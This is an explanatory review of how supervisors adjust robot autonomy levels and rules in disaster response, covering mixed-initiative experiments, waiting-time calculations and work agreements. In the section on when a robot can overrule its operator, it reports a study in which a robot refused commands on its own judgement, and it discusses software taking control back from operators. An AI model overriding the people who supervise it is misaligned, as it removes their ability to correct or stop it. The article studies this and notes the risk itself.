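# How human supervisors adjust robot autonomy rules, and how notification design affects their oversight

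## Robots whose autonomy a supervisor can adjust

Adjustable autonomy lets a robot's supervisor change how much the robot does by itself while it works. This supervisor, called the operator, oversees one or more robots, usually from a distance, and can intervene. Much of the research concerns dangerous places. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers from 2010 to 2021 on robots whose autonomy can change during operation. Search and rescue was the most common setting, with 13 papers, followed by military work with nine.

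An operator can change a robot's autonomy broadly, by taking manual control with a joystick, or narrowly, by requiring it to request approval before it opens a door. In both cases, the operator needs to know what the robot is doing under its current settings. A remote operator learns this mostly from messages on a screen, and a badly designed message can lead to the same accident as a badly chosen setting.

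Suppose a tank has ruptured at a solvent plant. The fire brigade's team leader sits in a command post upwind, with a map, three video feeds and a radio. Two ground robots are about to search the buildings nearest the leak, and a drone circles overhead with a thermal camera. The team leader can't drive all three machines at once, and she also has a crew in breathing apparatus waiting for the order to go in and a commander who wants regular updates.

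### Supervisory control and levels of autonomy

Instead, she uses supervisory control. She gives instructions from time to time and receives information more or less continuously, while a computer on each robot reads the sensors and works the motors. This takes less of her attention and works better over a bad radio link. When she drives a robot remotely, every correction has to cross the link, as does the picture that shows her whether it worked, whereas a robot that steers itself around a fallen beam doesn't need the link.

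Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about underwater vehicles when they set out a ladder of ten levels, on which the need for a person to intervene shrinks as one climbs. Many such ladders have followed. A level of autonomy is how much of a task the robot senses, decides and does without a person. For a search of one of the plant's buildings, four rungs are enough to show the idea:

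| Level | What the team leader does | What the ground robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers by joystick and looks for casualties in the camera picture | Follows the joystick, perhaps braking before a wall |
| Waypoints | Marks a route on the floor plan | Drives the route, avoids obstacles, stops at the end |
| Assigned task | Names a floor to search | Plans its own route, looks for people, reports back |
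| Full delegation | States the goal and watches progress | Picks the next floor or building itself and shares the work with the other robot |

Each increase in autonomy gives the team leader more time but less control. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) illustrates this trade-off with "neglect curves", which plot a robot's effectiveness against how long the operator has ignored it. A remotely driven robot starts out highly effective, but its effectiveness drops almost immediately when the operator looks away. A robot following waypoints stays effective until it runs out of them. A fully autonomous robot starts out less effective but stays at the same level however long it is ignored. The system described in the paper let one operator run two robots from a laptop and choose among five autonomy levels for each, including "dormant". The paper mostly describes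 planned experiments, including one in which the operator would steer a robot around a building while repeatedly subtracting seven from 3,653. The curves are therefore a design argument and had not yet been measured.

The limited scope of full autonomy also reflects the technology of the time. In 2001, a fully autonomous robot wandered about and drew a map. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) put one operator in charge of five robots in an outdoor rehearsal of lunar prospecting. At the highest level of autonomy, the robots chose their own objectives and shared their plans with one another. The operator could switch one robot or the whole team to a lower level, down to direct driving. One robot failed completely during the mission, but the team still finished 82.3% of its assigned tasks. The paper describes the operator's workload as "only" 78.2%, though that seems high for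 someone who also has a crew to direct.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) gives searching a building as an example of a task for full autonomy, because it is well understood and well defined. Its example of a case where autonomy should be reduced is an unreliable drone near civilians. It argues that a team should write down beforehand, with some precision, the conditions under which the level will change. The solvent plant falls between the two examples. Searching is routine, but this building may hold both vapour and people, and nobody at the command post knows in which rooms. A level that was sensible at the front door may be wrong on the second floor, and a person or an automated system then has to change it.

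### Who starts the change

Under adjustable autonomy, the team leader changes the robot's level of autonomy, for instance by taking the joystick when she sees it hesitating on a staircase. Under adaptive autonomy, the system changes the level itself, as when the radio link drops and the robot carries on alone. Mixed-initiative control lets either of them start a change.

The boundary is less obvious when the robot can request a change in its autonomy level. Reinmund and colleagues describe a design in which the robot does this whenever it predicts trouble, and the operator may refuse. They count this as human initiative because the robot cannot change the level on its own. That seems right, since the request gives the operator information but leaves the decision to her.

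*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how people work with large groups of robots, describes problems with each approach. Leaving every change to the operator takes time, and she is likely to be slowest when she is overloaded and the change matters most. Some operators also restrict the robots tightly and lose time, while others give them so much freedom that their behaviour drifts from what the operator wanted. Adaptive autonomy removes the burden of making these changes, but the software has to judge the moment correctly, since a sudden change at the wrong time can be inappropriate or annoying. Mixed-initiative control lets the person intervene in the software's decision, so the person and the software have to keep track of each other.

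Hardin and Goodrich (2009) compared all three in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*. Their participants had ten minutes to find five missing people in a simulated wilderness, using 200 robotic searchers.

- Under adaptive autonomy, participants only sorted the objects that the robots found into clues and junk. A confirmed clue set off a closer search around it.
- Under adjustable autonomy, participants controlled every change themselves and assigned robots to search areas.
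- Under mixed-initiative control, both routes were open, and robots that finished an area chose the next one.

In a first experiment with 12 participants, the arrangement made no significant difference to how many missing people were found. Hardin and Goodrich then made the robots slower and worse at spotting things, so that human direction mattered more, and repeated the comparison with 18 participants. This time the arrangements differed on nearly every measure, and the mixed one did best overall.

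This is decent evidence for letting robots take some initiative, though it doesn't isolate the effect of who starts the change. Robots under adjustable autonomy could finish a sweep and then stand idle until the participant gave them something to do, whereas the mixed-initiative robots did not. Hardin and Goodrich concluded that mixed initiative seems to require robots that can make progress without waiting for a person. Reinmund and colleagues' review cites a later experiment by Chiou and colleagues, published by 2021, in which mixed-initiative control improved both performance and workload over operator-only switching in a navigation task. That experiment was also a simulation. Of the 28 experiments in the review, half took place in virtual environments and 11 relied on students, so these results are limited evidence about how mixed initiative would work for a fire officer at a command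 post.

Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Only 30 of the 42 papers define their central concept, and those 30 use six different terms for it. Some authors use "adjustable" for changes by the operator and "adaptive" for changes by the system. Others treat the two words as synonyms, along with "sliding autonomy" and "mixed-initiative control". Reinmund and colleagues use "variable autonomy" for all of these, and define it as an interaction strategy between people and robots in which the robot's level of autonomy varies during operation "in response to changes ...". The definition deliberately does not specify who makes the change.

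The term is still used loosely. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), which concerns robots that take apart electric-car batteries, defines variable autonomy as a robot's ability to adjust its own independence, but also counts operators changing the robots' objectives partway through as "autonomy adjustment". A team leader can change a robot's goal, for example by sending it to a different building, without necessarily changing how autonomous it is.

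### Changing a level and changing a rule

An autonomy level applies to the whole robot. Suppose a ground robot is searching the second floor well as an assigned task, and the plant manager radios to warn that some of the closed doors there are holding back vapour. The team leader wants to change only how the robot handles those doors. If she can adjust only the robot's level, she can lower it to waypoints or remote driving, but then she has to take back all the steering she had delegated as well as control of the doors.

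An autonomy rule gives her that. It joins an explicit condition to an instruction, and it fixes something the robot does alone, something it must ask about, or somebody it must tell. Her robots might carry these:

- **Action:** if the gas reading passes the brigade's limit, the ground robot backs out to the last place where the reading was safe.
- **Asking:** if a closed door blocks the way to an unsearched room, the ground robot asks the team leader before opening it.
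- **Notifying:** if the drone's thermal camera picks up a person on a roof, the drone tells the team leader and the leader of the waiting crew.

The supervisor can tighten the door rule without changing the robot's route planning. The roof rule affects only what people on the ground know, not where the drone flies. Some disaster-response researchers record such rules as work agreements, which are commitments between named team members that each member must accept, and have used them in field trials.

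Most published systems give the operator coarser control, though a few come close. In MOSAIC, the operator can disable particular actions of a single robot while it keeps working. An interface by Lin and Goodrich let an operator limit where and for how long a simulated drone could fly by itself. Reinmund and colleagues, who describe the interface, call this granular control and point out that it requires designers to be much more specific about which behaviours will change.

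The argument over levels of autonomy gives some reason to want the finer control. A single scale implies that a person loses control as the robot gains autonomy. The review reports an objection from Bradshaw and colleagues that a more autonomous system doesn't necessarily need less human control, and that it tends to create new and demanding work for its operator. Shneiderman proposed treating autonomy and human control as separate dimensions, so that a design can score high on both. Under the door rule, for example, the robot runs the entire search while the team leader still controls every door.

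Rules also have a drawback, which is that they are harder to keep track of than a dial. The team leader can read a dial's position at a glance, but three robots with a dozen rules each give her 36 conditions to remember, some of which may conflict. The review offers little help in choosing between levels and rules. It found no study that addressed even the easier question of how a set of intermediate levels compares with simple switching between manual and autonomous control.

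### Seeing what a rule does

Whether she sets a level or a rule, the team leader relies on her situation awareness, or her knowledge of what the robots and their surroundings are doing and will do next. A particularly troublesome gap in this knowledge is mode confusion, which is believing that a robot is following one mode or rule when it is following another. If she thinks the door rule is on when it is off, she will wait for the robot's question without realizing that it won't ask.

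The usual remedy is a notification, which is any message from the system about an event, a state or an action. An alert is a notification meant to get the supervisor's attention immediately because she may have to act. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers. One of them, from an aviation rule, requires warnings that reach at least two senses, such as a light together with a sound. Thirty-five concern keeping the system's status visible, and ten concern telling the operator about a change of mode. The reason given for those ten is that people who misread the system's state take the wrong action or none, which is mode confusion, though the paper doesn't use that term.

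A typical requirement, from a NASA standard, is that a robot shall notify its operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations. This is sensible, but it suits autonomy levels better than rules. The ground robot on the second floor stays in "assigned task" mode whether or not it asks about doors, so a display could show the correct mode without showing that someone had removed the door rule.

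An operator can correct a rule only if she can see its effect, which is the difference between what the robot does or reports with the rule and what it would have done or reported without it. If the door rule is too broad and the robot asks about every cupboard, the team leader will know within minutes and can narrow it. A rule that is too narrow is harder to notice. If the door rule was written with only hinged doors in mind, the robot might raise a roller shutter without asking and let the vapour through, while the team leader's screen shows it making good progress.

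Hardin and Goodrich's other apparent requirement for mixed-initiative control is an interface that helps the operator quickly understand and modify what several robots are doing and intend to do. The operator has to understand the robots' behavior before modifying it, and long stretches of good performance can erode that understanding. Hussein and colleagues warn that after steady success, an operator is unlikely to notice when the robots begin to fail. The roof rule makes this worse because most of the time the drone is correct to send nothing. An hour without a message may mean that the roofs are empty, or that the sun has warmed them until a human body no longer stands out in the thermal image. An operator at the command post cannot tell the difference.

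## Deciding who may change the robot's autonomy

The main reason to let a robot's software start some autonomy changes is that an operator who can't tell the robot is in trouble won't make them in time. The main drawback is that the software often can't determine why the robot has stopped, and the operator may have stopped it on purpose.

Suppose the team leader at the solvent plant is driving a ground robot by joystick when the crew in breathing apparatus radios her. She lets go of the joystick, and the robot stops in a corridor. Under adjustable autonomy, it stays there until she looks back at the screen. Under adaptive autonomy, the software detects the lack of progress and sends the robot on to its destination. This helps if she had forgotten about the robot, but if she had parked it beside a drum to read the label to the crew through its camera, she loses her view of the label. Mixed-initiative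 control keeps the robot working while she is busy and lets her take back control, but the software may then override her.

Permission to change a robot's autonomy therefore covers both who may start a change and whose choice stands in a disagreement. Experimenters have mostly varied who starts the change, but several of their results depend just as much on whose choice stands.

### Switching by the operator, the software or both

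A group at the University of Birmingham ran some of the most careful comparisons, using a robot with two levels of autonomy. The operator either drove the robot by joystick or clicked a destination on a map, and the robot navigated there on its own.

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, first tested whether the ability to switch control modes was useful. They recruited 24 people and got usable data from 23. Each participant took a simulated robot through a maze and back, once using only a joystick, once only clicking destinations, and once with a button to switch between the two. In one stretch of the maze, noise in the laser scanner disrupted the robot's navigation. In another, the experimenter distracted the participant with ten cards showing pairs of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether each pair matched. The card task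 took priority over driving.

Participants who could switch finished in 414 seconds on average, compared with 430 by joystick and 484 by clicking destinations. They had 0.57 collisions per run, compared with 2.43 by joystick. Most of the joystick collisions happened when people tried to drive while doing the card task. Participants rated switching as more work than clicking destinations, and described it as stressful but "more fun".

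These operators were well trained. Before the experiment, each had to finish an obstacle course in all three modes without a collision. With that training and only one robot to supervise, they judged well when to switch modes. They could also anticipate trouble, for example by taking the joystick when sensor noise first appeared, whereas software that monitors the robot's progress can react only after progress has dropped.

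Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, then built software of that sort. A route planner with a clean map calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. Subtracting the robot's actual speed gives an error, *e*, which the software smooths at each step *t*:

*E*ₜ = 0.06 *e*ₜ + 0.94 *E*ₜ₋₁

A brief stop barely changes *E*, while a long one raises it. The researchers chose the weights and a threshold of 0.07 metres per second by replaying the 2016 runs and looking for settings that would have made the system switch when the human operators did. The first version switched whenever *E* crossed the threshold, which happened far too often in a pilot test. The final version replaced the sharp threshold with graded categories of error. It also didn't switch while the robot was reversing, because the researchers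 assumed that someone was getting it out of a corner.

Sixteen of the original participants returned seven months later and repeated the maze under adaptive autonomy and under mixed-initiative control. They finished faster under both than they had with operator-only switching, and mixed-initiative control was fastest. Reinmund and colleagues' review cites this result in favour of mixed initiative, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Everyone had already practised in the same maze, so some of the 44-second improvement may be due to learning. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for four participants.

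The software may still have helped just by being available. Most participants trusted it to take over if they neglected the robot, and they did the card task about as fast as when they had no robot to drive.

The next experiment used a real robot in a university building and rotated the order of the arrangements, which removes most of the practice problem. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier experiment, used the robot to search offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing living and dead casualties. They then sketched what they had found on a floor plan. A box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the robot's laser, and one office had poor Wi-Fi.

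| Experiment | Who could switch | Mean time (seconds) | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, simulation, 23 people | Nobody, joystick only | 430 | 47.8 |
| | Nobody, clicked destinations only | 484 | 35.2 |
| | Operator | 414 | 41.4 |
| 2019, simulation, 16 of the same people | Operator (their 2016 runs) | 419 | 43.6 |
| | Software | 392 | 28.9 |
| | Either | 374 | 33.2 |
| 2019, real robot, 12 people | Nobody, joystick only | 366 | 38.9 |
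| | Operator | 328 | 25.9 |
| | Either | 350 | 29.9 |

With the real robot, operator-only switching had the best average time and clearly beat the joystick. Mixed-initiative control fell between the two, but the experiment was too small to show whether it differed from either.

Chiou and colleagues blame conflict between the participants and the software over control of the robot. Some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or took a while to squeeze past the box. The software detected that the robot was not approaching its destination and switched it to autonomy, and the participants switched it back. There were 15 switches per run under mixed-initiative control, compared with nine when only the operator could switch. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have wasted time, or the software may have intervened more for people who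 were already struggling. Participants said they generally trusted the software but found it intrusive at times.

The researchers had assumed that people would willingly hand over control when the software tried to take it. This was true in the maze, where the only task was to drive to the other end, but not once people had a reason to leave the route, as they do when searching a building.

### What the operator loses when the robot switches

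*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) also measured whether operators still knew what the robot was doing, which completion times don't show. Participants worked in a simulated office and had a second task to do, while either they or the robot controlled the shift between remote driving and remote monitoring. Robot-initiated switching made the work more efficient and lowered workload compared with operator-initiated switching, but it reduced situation awareness.

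A likely explanation is that people who have to decide when to switch must keep watching, which adds work but also keeps them aware. If so, the lower workload in the 2019 simulation came with some loss of awareness. However, the 2025 study measured participants' perceived awareness, and someone who has lost track of a robot may not know it. People who have just made a string of decisions may also feel better informed than they are.

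Letting the robots change their own autonomy saves the team leader time throughout the search, but she might not realize she has lost track of which rooms are clear until the commander asks.

### What an operator's interventions are worth

If staying involved takes that much attention, it matters how much it improves the result. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, using 16 search missions with real robots. They began with four one-hour runs in Queensland caves, recorded while their team competed in a US military research agency's contest for underground search robots. During these runs, the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, which raised the possibility that the robots hardly needed them.

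The other 12 missions tested this on an outdoor course in Brisbane. Each lasted half an hour, with three or four ground robots and 16 hidden objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. In six missions the operator could intervene at will. In the other six, described as "full autonomy", nobody directed the robots after launch, but the operator still checked what they reported finding because the automatic detectors raised so many false alarms.

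When an operator was free to intervene, the teams covered about 11% more ground and found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 otherwise. Safety staff stopped a robot twice in those missions and three times in the others, too few stops to compare.

Most of the difference in objects comes from one pair of missions, in which an obstacle had created a narrow gap. The unaided robots failed to get past it and found seven objects, while the team with an operator found 14 on the same course. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 74 out of 80. Because the operator's freedom to intervene helped very little except on the run that went wrong, a short trial could easily have made it look useless.

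The operators mostly used that freedom lightly. For 70% of the mission time, the robots worked by themselves on tasks or areas that the operator had given priority. But the operators rated these missions as more demanding, and they were slower to look at the robots' finds, taking 1 minute 43 seconds on average, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't allowed to steer. Familiarity may explain some of that gap, because the same operator always did the mission without steering second, on the same course.

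Watching the robots work autonomously made the operators less inclined to intervene. One recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators had lost confidence in the robots, taken control and damaged them by rolling them over. There were only two operators, and each had done about 100 runs. A fire officer who uses the robots twice a year would probably intervene at different moments and less well.

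### When the robot can overrule the operator

In Brisbane the operator could always overrule the robots when the mission rules allowed intervention. Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, tried the opposite. Ten students played explorers on a distant planet. Each had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for measuring rocks, while directing a simulated robot by voice to a spot with a signal good enough to transmit the results. Each run lasted four minutes, and students who didn't transmit in time failed.

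Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could act by itself. The second robot's software ranked its goals by multiplying importance by urgency. The urgency of obeying commands stayed constant, while the urgency of finding a signal and transmitting rose as time ran out. After 150 seconds the robot would look for a signal unprompted, and after 195 seconds it would begin transmitting. It refused commands that interfered with finding a signal or transmitting and gave its reason, for example that it couldn't stop because it was looking for a place to transmit.

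The students transmitted successfully in an average of 2.6 of three runs with the independent robot and 0.8 with the obedient one. They also gave the independent robot fewer commands, 54 compared with 80. It refused at least one order from nine of the ten students, yet on average they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot, which followed every order. They also found the independent robot more helpful.

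This experiment tested people's tolerance only with a robot that was right to refuse. Its deadline was real, its plan worked, and the students knew nothing that would have made the refusal a mistake. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a follow-up with a robot whose initiative harmed the mission, which would be a much harder test. At the plant, a ground robot that refused to stop because its search was running late might be driving towards a leak that the team leader had just heard about.

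Six years later, people were less forgiving of software that gave them no say. Giele, Mioch and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, had 12 participants explore a virtual office building after an earthquake in three 15-minute sessions, plus a thirteenth who did one session. The software could change the robot's autonomy separately for navigation, avoiding obstacles, recognising victims and processing information. It estimated the participant's workload from three things: how much of the time they were occupied, how often they switched between tasks, and how demanding the thinking was. When the estimate suggested overload, boredom or fixation on one task, the software scored the possible ways of dividing the work:

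utility = (*L* + *C*) / 2

*L* is high when a division would keep the person's workload in a healthy range. *C* is high when switching to that division would cause little disruption, and it is lowered if the switch would change something again within five minutes. The software then imposed the division with the highest score.

On two of the three workload measures, the changes went significantly in the direction the model predicted, though the correlations were modest (0.43 and 0.32). Participants rated the timing of the changes 2.65 out of 5 and their appropriateness 2.10, and they found it hard to trust the software and to accept having no control over it. The students in 2009 could see the clock, and their robot explained itself, which may account for some of the difference in reception. Giele and colleagues propose two ideas that they did not test. The software could make the decision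 under high workload and only offer suggestions under low workload, and operators could use work agreements to restrict beforehand which tasks the robots may take over, and when.

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) kept the last word with the person and varied how much initiative the robot took. Fifty people sorted deliveries with a robot in a simulated office, ten with each of five versions of it. Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy, and the fifth changed its level according to five criteria:

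- how confident the robot is that it can do the task
- how bad a failure would be
- what the person seems to know and intend
- which of them would do the task better
- whether the change would require the person to do something differently

For instance, the robot fetched a label if it was sure which colour the person needed, and asked if it was unsure. The more autonomous versions could object once to a command they rated as a poor choice, but then had to carry it out.

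The situational version had the highest mean score, 220, followed by 211 for the version with fixed high autonomy. According to the paper's abstract, team performance was best with the situational robot, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant. Teams with the situational robot and teams with fixed high autonomy both accepted significantly more deliveries than teams at the three lower levels, so this is only weak evidence that changing the level is better than keeping it high.

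The pilot study is more informative about how initiative goes wrong. Participants liked the robot bringing a label they were about to need, but they were confused and annoyed when it brought a blue label to somebody handling green documents. The robot could fetch a label but misjudged what the person needed, so checking only the robot's competence would have missed the problem.

### Asking, waiting and then deciding alone

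The robot can also offer the decision to the operator and take it back if she doesn't answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) calls such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. It is a conditional sequence of two types of action. One hands a decision to somebody else or takes it back, and the other changes the robot's commitments to its teammates so that waiting does less damage. A ground robot might ask the team leader a question, tell the second robot to carry on without it, wait a little longer, and then choose for itself.

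Scerri and his co-authors choose the sequence with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing the action with the best expected result in each situation when outcomes are uncertain. They used it in a working system that helped a research group with its daily activities. Later researchers, including Rigter and colleagues in 2020, have proposed that robots learn when to hand over control.

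A simpler calculation shows how long a robot should wait for the operator to reply. Her reply rate, *r*, is the chance per second that she answers, given that she hasn't yet. The gain, *G*, is how much better her decision is expected to be than the robot's own. The loss from delay, per second, after *t* seconds is *c*(*t*).

Now consider waiting for one more very short interval, *dt*. The chance that her answer arrives in it is *r* × *dt*, so the expected gain is *r* × *G* × *dt*. The delay costs *c*(*t*) × *dt*. The interval cancels, and the robot should keep waiting as long as

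*r* × *G* > *c*(*t*)

In an invented example, the ground robot reaches a junction on the second floor and prompts the team leader to choose which corridor to search first. She takes 20 seconds to reply on average, so *r* is 1/20, or 0.05 per second. Her choice is worth 10 points more than the robot's because she has spoken to the plant manager about who works where. The expected benefit of waiting is therefore 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points per second. Delay loses 0.01*t* points per second, a rate that rises as people breathe the vapour. The loss rate reaches 0.5 at 50 seconds, so the robot then stops waiting and picks a corridor.

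By then there is a 92% chance that she has answered, so the robot decides alone about one time in 12. This policy gains an average of 6.3 points per request compared with never asking. Giving up after 20 seconds would gain 5.3 and waiting indefinitely would gain 6.0, so with these numbers, giving up too early loses more than waiting too long.

After 40 seconds of silence, it is still worth the robot's while to wait another second, because it would lose 0.4 points for a one-in-20 chance of gaining 10, an expected gain of 0.5. The points already lost don't affect this choice, since the robot can't recover them by giving up. Waiting can therefore remain worthwhile even though 50 seconds of silence loses 12.5 points in total, more than the team leader's answer was ever worth.

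The same calculation covers the second type of action in a transfer-of-control strategy. If sending the other robot down one of the corridors halves the cost of delay, that cost becomes 0.005*t* and the stopping time doubles to 100 seconds.

The rule's weakest assumption is the constant reply rate. It implies that an operator who has been silent for 40 seconds is just as likely to answer in the next second as one who has only just received the question. In practice, a long silence suggests that she never saw it. If one request in five fails to reach her, then the longer the robot waits, the more likely it is that this request was one of them, and the stopping time falls from 50 seconds to about 26.

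The reply rate can also rise during the wait. If the team leader has to study a photograph for 15 seconds before she can answer, the chance of a reply in the first second is zero, so a robot that looks only one second ahead will stop waiting almost immediately. It would have to compare whole waiting periods instead.

The robot in the example stops waiting at a definite time because the penalty for delay rises. With a constant penalty of 0.3 points per second, it would wait forever, and with a constant 0.6 it wouldn't wait at all. A falling penalty causes a different error. If the robot is blocking a stairwell that the crew needs for the next ten seconds, the penalty for waiting is high now and low afterwards. Under the rule, the robot decides at once, even though waiting out those ten seconds might be worthwhile. Looking only one moment ahead is safe when the benefit of waiting starts above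 the penalty, drops below it once and stays there.

Someone also has to estimate the gain, *G*. The stopping time is proportional to *G*, so a robot that overrates its own judgement and sets *G* at 5 will wait only 25 seconds. The robot is poorly placed to make this estimate because the operator's advantage often comes from information the robot lacks.

### Conditions that favour each arrangement

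These experiments all concerned levels of autonomy, the division of tasks or the robot's freedom to act. None let operators edit an autonomy rule, so applying the results to rules is an inference. It is a fairly natural one, because a rule can specify who may change what for a single decision, and the right arrangement seems to vary between decisions.

Operator-only switching suits a trained person with few robots and enough time to watch them, particularly when she knows things the robot can't sense. It also suits actions that can't be undone. The team leader would probably want the door rule to work this way, with the robot never opening the door unless she tells it to, however long it has waited, because her decision is very valuable if the door is holding back vapour.

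Robot-initiated switching makes most sense when the operator can't respond in time and the robot can measure the trigger reliably. Backing out when the gas reading passes the brigade's limit is a good candidate, because the robot may have lost its radio link by then and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. The 2025 result on situation awareness is a reason to make sure the operator learns of the switch as soon as the link allows.

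Mixed-initiative control is better suited to long searches in which the operator's attention comes and goes, and both she and the robot sometimes have the better information. The Birmingham building search suggests deciding beforehand who wins a disagreement and giving her a way to mark a detour as intentional. For choices such as which corridor to search first, a time limit on her reply partly settles who decides, provided that she can see it counting down. Some people will still take the controls more often than the task requires. Participants who switched often in Birmingham in 2016 were still doing so seven months later, when the software could switch for them.

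## Writing an autonomy rule that people and robots can both follow

To use any of these arrangements, someone has to write a rule precise enough for a robot's software to check and plain enough for a fire officer to know what she has agreed to.

The team leader at the solvent plant wants a rule for times when she can't talk to a robot. If its battery falls below 20% and she is busy, it returns to base and reports on arrival. This rule leaves out what the robot should do at 19% when she is free, and whether it should turn round if she becomes free while it is halfway home.

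### The six parts of a work agreement

The team leader could record this rule as a work agreement. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, looked for the smallest set of concepts that could express one, and settled on six. They tested the framework in TRADR, a European project on robots for disaster response. The battery rule might look like this:

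| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Creditor | The team leader |
| Debtor | Ground robot 1 |
| Antecedent | The robot's battery is below 20% and the team leader is busy |
| Consequent | The robot drives to base, then reports its arrival to the team leader |
| Lifespan | Until 15:30, when a relief team takes over |
| Acceptance | The team leader and ground robot 1 have both accepted |

The creditor receives the commitment and the debtor carries it out. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)*, by Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues (2018), requires at least one of each, and nobody can be both in the same agreement. An agreement can have several debtors, so the team leader could enter both ground robots. She would then have to specify whether one low battery brings back one robot or both, so writing two agreements is probably easier.

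The antecedent is the condition that triggers the rule. TRADR's software stored a battery percentage for every robot, so the first half of this antecedent is easy to check. "Busy" is much harder to check. In the project's 2017 evaluation, a human observer judged people's workload during the mission and typed it into the database, and the robots used these judgments to time their notifications. Few fire brigades could spare someone for that. The team leader could define "busy" as talking on the radio, which software can detect, but then she would count as free while studying a gas map. A "busy" button would cover that case, but only if she remembered to press it.

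The 20% also needs some thought. If a robot uses *r* percentage points of charge per minute, is *d* minutes from base and should arrive with a reserve of *m*, it has to turn back when its charge falls to

*r* × *d* + *m*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot uses one percentage point of battery per minute and should reach base with five points left. If it is ten minutes from base, it must leave by 15%, so a 20% threshold is safe. At the far end of the site, 25 minutes away, it must leave by 30%, and if it waited until 20% it would run out of power five minutes short of base. A threshold that changes with the robot's distance from base is safer, but the team leader can no longer predict from the battery reading alone when the robot will leave.

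The designer has to decide when the consequent counts as finished. A report could count once the robot has sent it, once it appears on the team leader's screen, or once she has acknowledged it. If sending is enough, the robot can meet its commitment while she still thinks the robot is on the second floor. She also hears nothing between the robot's departure and its arrival, which can mislead her in other ways.

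The lifespan determines when the agreement stops applying, and without one the agreement applies indefinitely. Acceptance comes last because the parties need to see the other entries first. When the team leader accepts, she acknowledges that the robot may leave the search without asking her. A robot's acceptance is useful only if its software first checks that the robot can measure the condition and do the task.

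### Commitments between software agents

The financial vocabulary comes from research on software agents, which are programs that act for different people or organisations and have to rely on one another. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as

*C*(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*)

Here the debtor *x* is committed to the creditor *y*, within a group *G*, to bring about a condition *p*. The group supplies the norms and settles disputes between debtor and creditor. At the plant, the group would be the fire brigade, with its standing orders. The six parts of a work agreement don't include the group, so a brigade using work agreements would have to record elsewhere who settles disputes.

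Artificial intelligence researchers had mostly used "commitment" to mean a program's attachment to its own beliefs or plans. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a history of the idea, Singh contrasts this with a social commitment, which links two parties and can exist regardless of what either believes or intends. Social commitments suit robots well because the team leader can check whether a robot came back without knowing how it reasons.

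The 1999 formula doesn't include a condition. Singh later remarked that early work hadn't always emphasised conditions. Later versions join a condition (the antecedent) to what is promised (the consequent), as work agreements do. In these versions, an unconditional commitment is one whose antecedent is already true.

The 1999 paper also lists six things that can happen to a commitment. Someone creates it, and the debtor either discharges it by bringing about the condition or cancels it. The creditor or the group can release the debtor, for example when the team leader decides she would rather lose the robot than its camera picture. The duty can also pass to a new debtor, or the commitment to a new creditor. A change of creditor would be useful at 15:30, when the relief team leader needs to inherit some rules and drop others. Singh considered the terms for revoking a commitment as important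 as those for satisfying it, yet it is easy to write the battery rule without saying how it can be revoked.

### Accepted rules and active rules

A rule is accepted once all its parties have agreed to it. An accepted rule is active, meaning the robot should act on it, when its condition is true. In TRADR, the framework recorded acceptance, while the software acting for the debtor determined whether the rule was active. The team leader therefore can't tell from a list of accepted rules which ones a robot is currently acting on.

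Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, give commitments a more detailed life cycle. A commitment starts as "conditional", becomes "detached" when its antecedent is true and becomes "satisfied" when its consequent is. They use "active" for both conditional and detached commitments. If a brigade bought two systems, one built on each vocabulary, "active" on one screen would mean that a robot is driving home and on the other that it might do so later.

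An invented afternoon shows the battery rule in both. The robot uses one point of charge per minute and is ten minutes from base.

| Time | Event | As a work agreement | As a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | The team leader proposes the rule | Proposed | Not yet created |
| 14:00 | Both parties accept; battery at 60% | Accepted, not active | Conditional |
| 14:41 | Battery reaches 19%; she is free | Accepted, not active | Conditional |
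| 14:43 | The crew radios her; the robot turns back | Active | Detached |
| 14:46 | The call ends; the robot is still on its way | Unclear | Detached |
| 14:53 | The robot arrives with 7% and reports | Task done | Satisfied |
| 15:30 | The lifespan ends | No longer applies | Already satisfied |

At 14:46 the team leader is free again, so the antecedent is false. Under Singh's definition, a commitment stays detached once its antecedent has come true, so the robot keeps driving. A work agreement, however, is active only while its antecedent is true, although the robot may already have adopted the return as a goal. One programmer could reasonably make the robot continue, while another could make it resume searching, in which case it might turn round again at the next radio call. The rule needs an extra sentence stating that once the robot has started back, it keeps going unless the team leader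 stops it.

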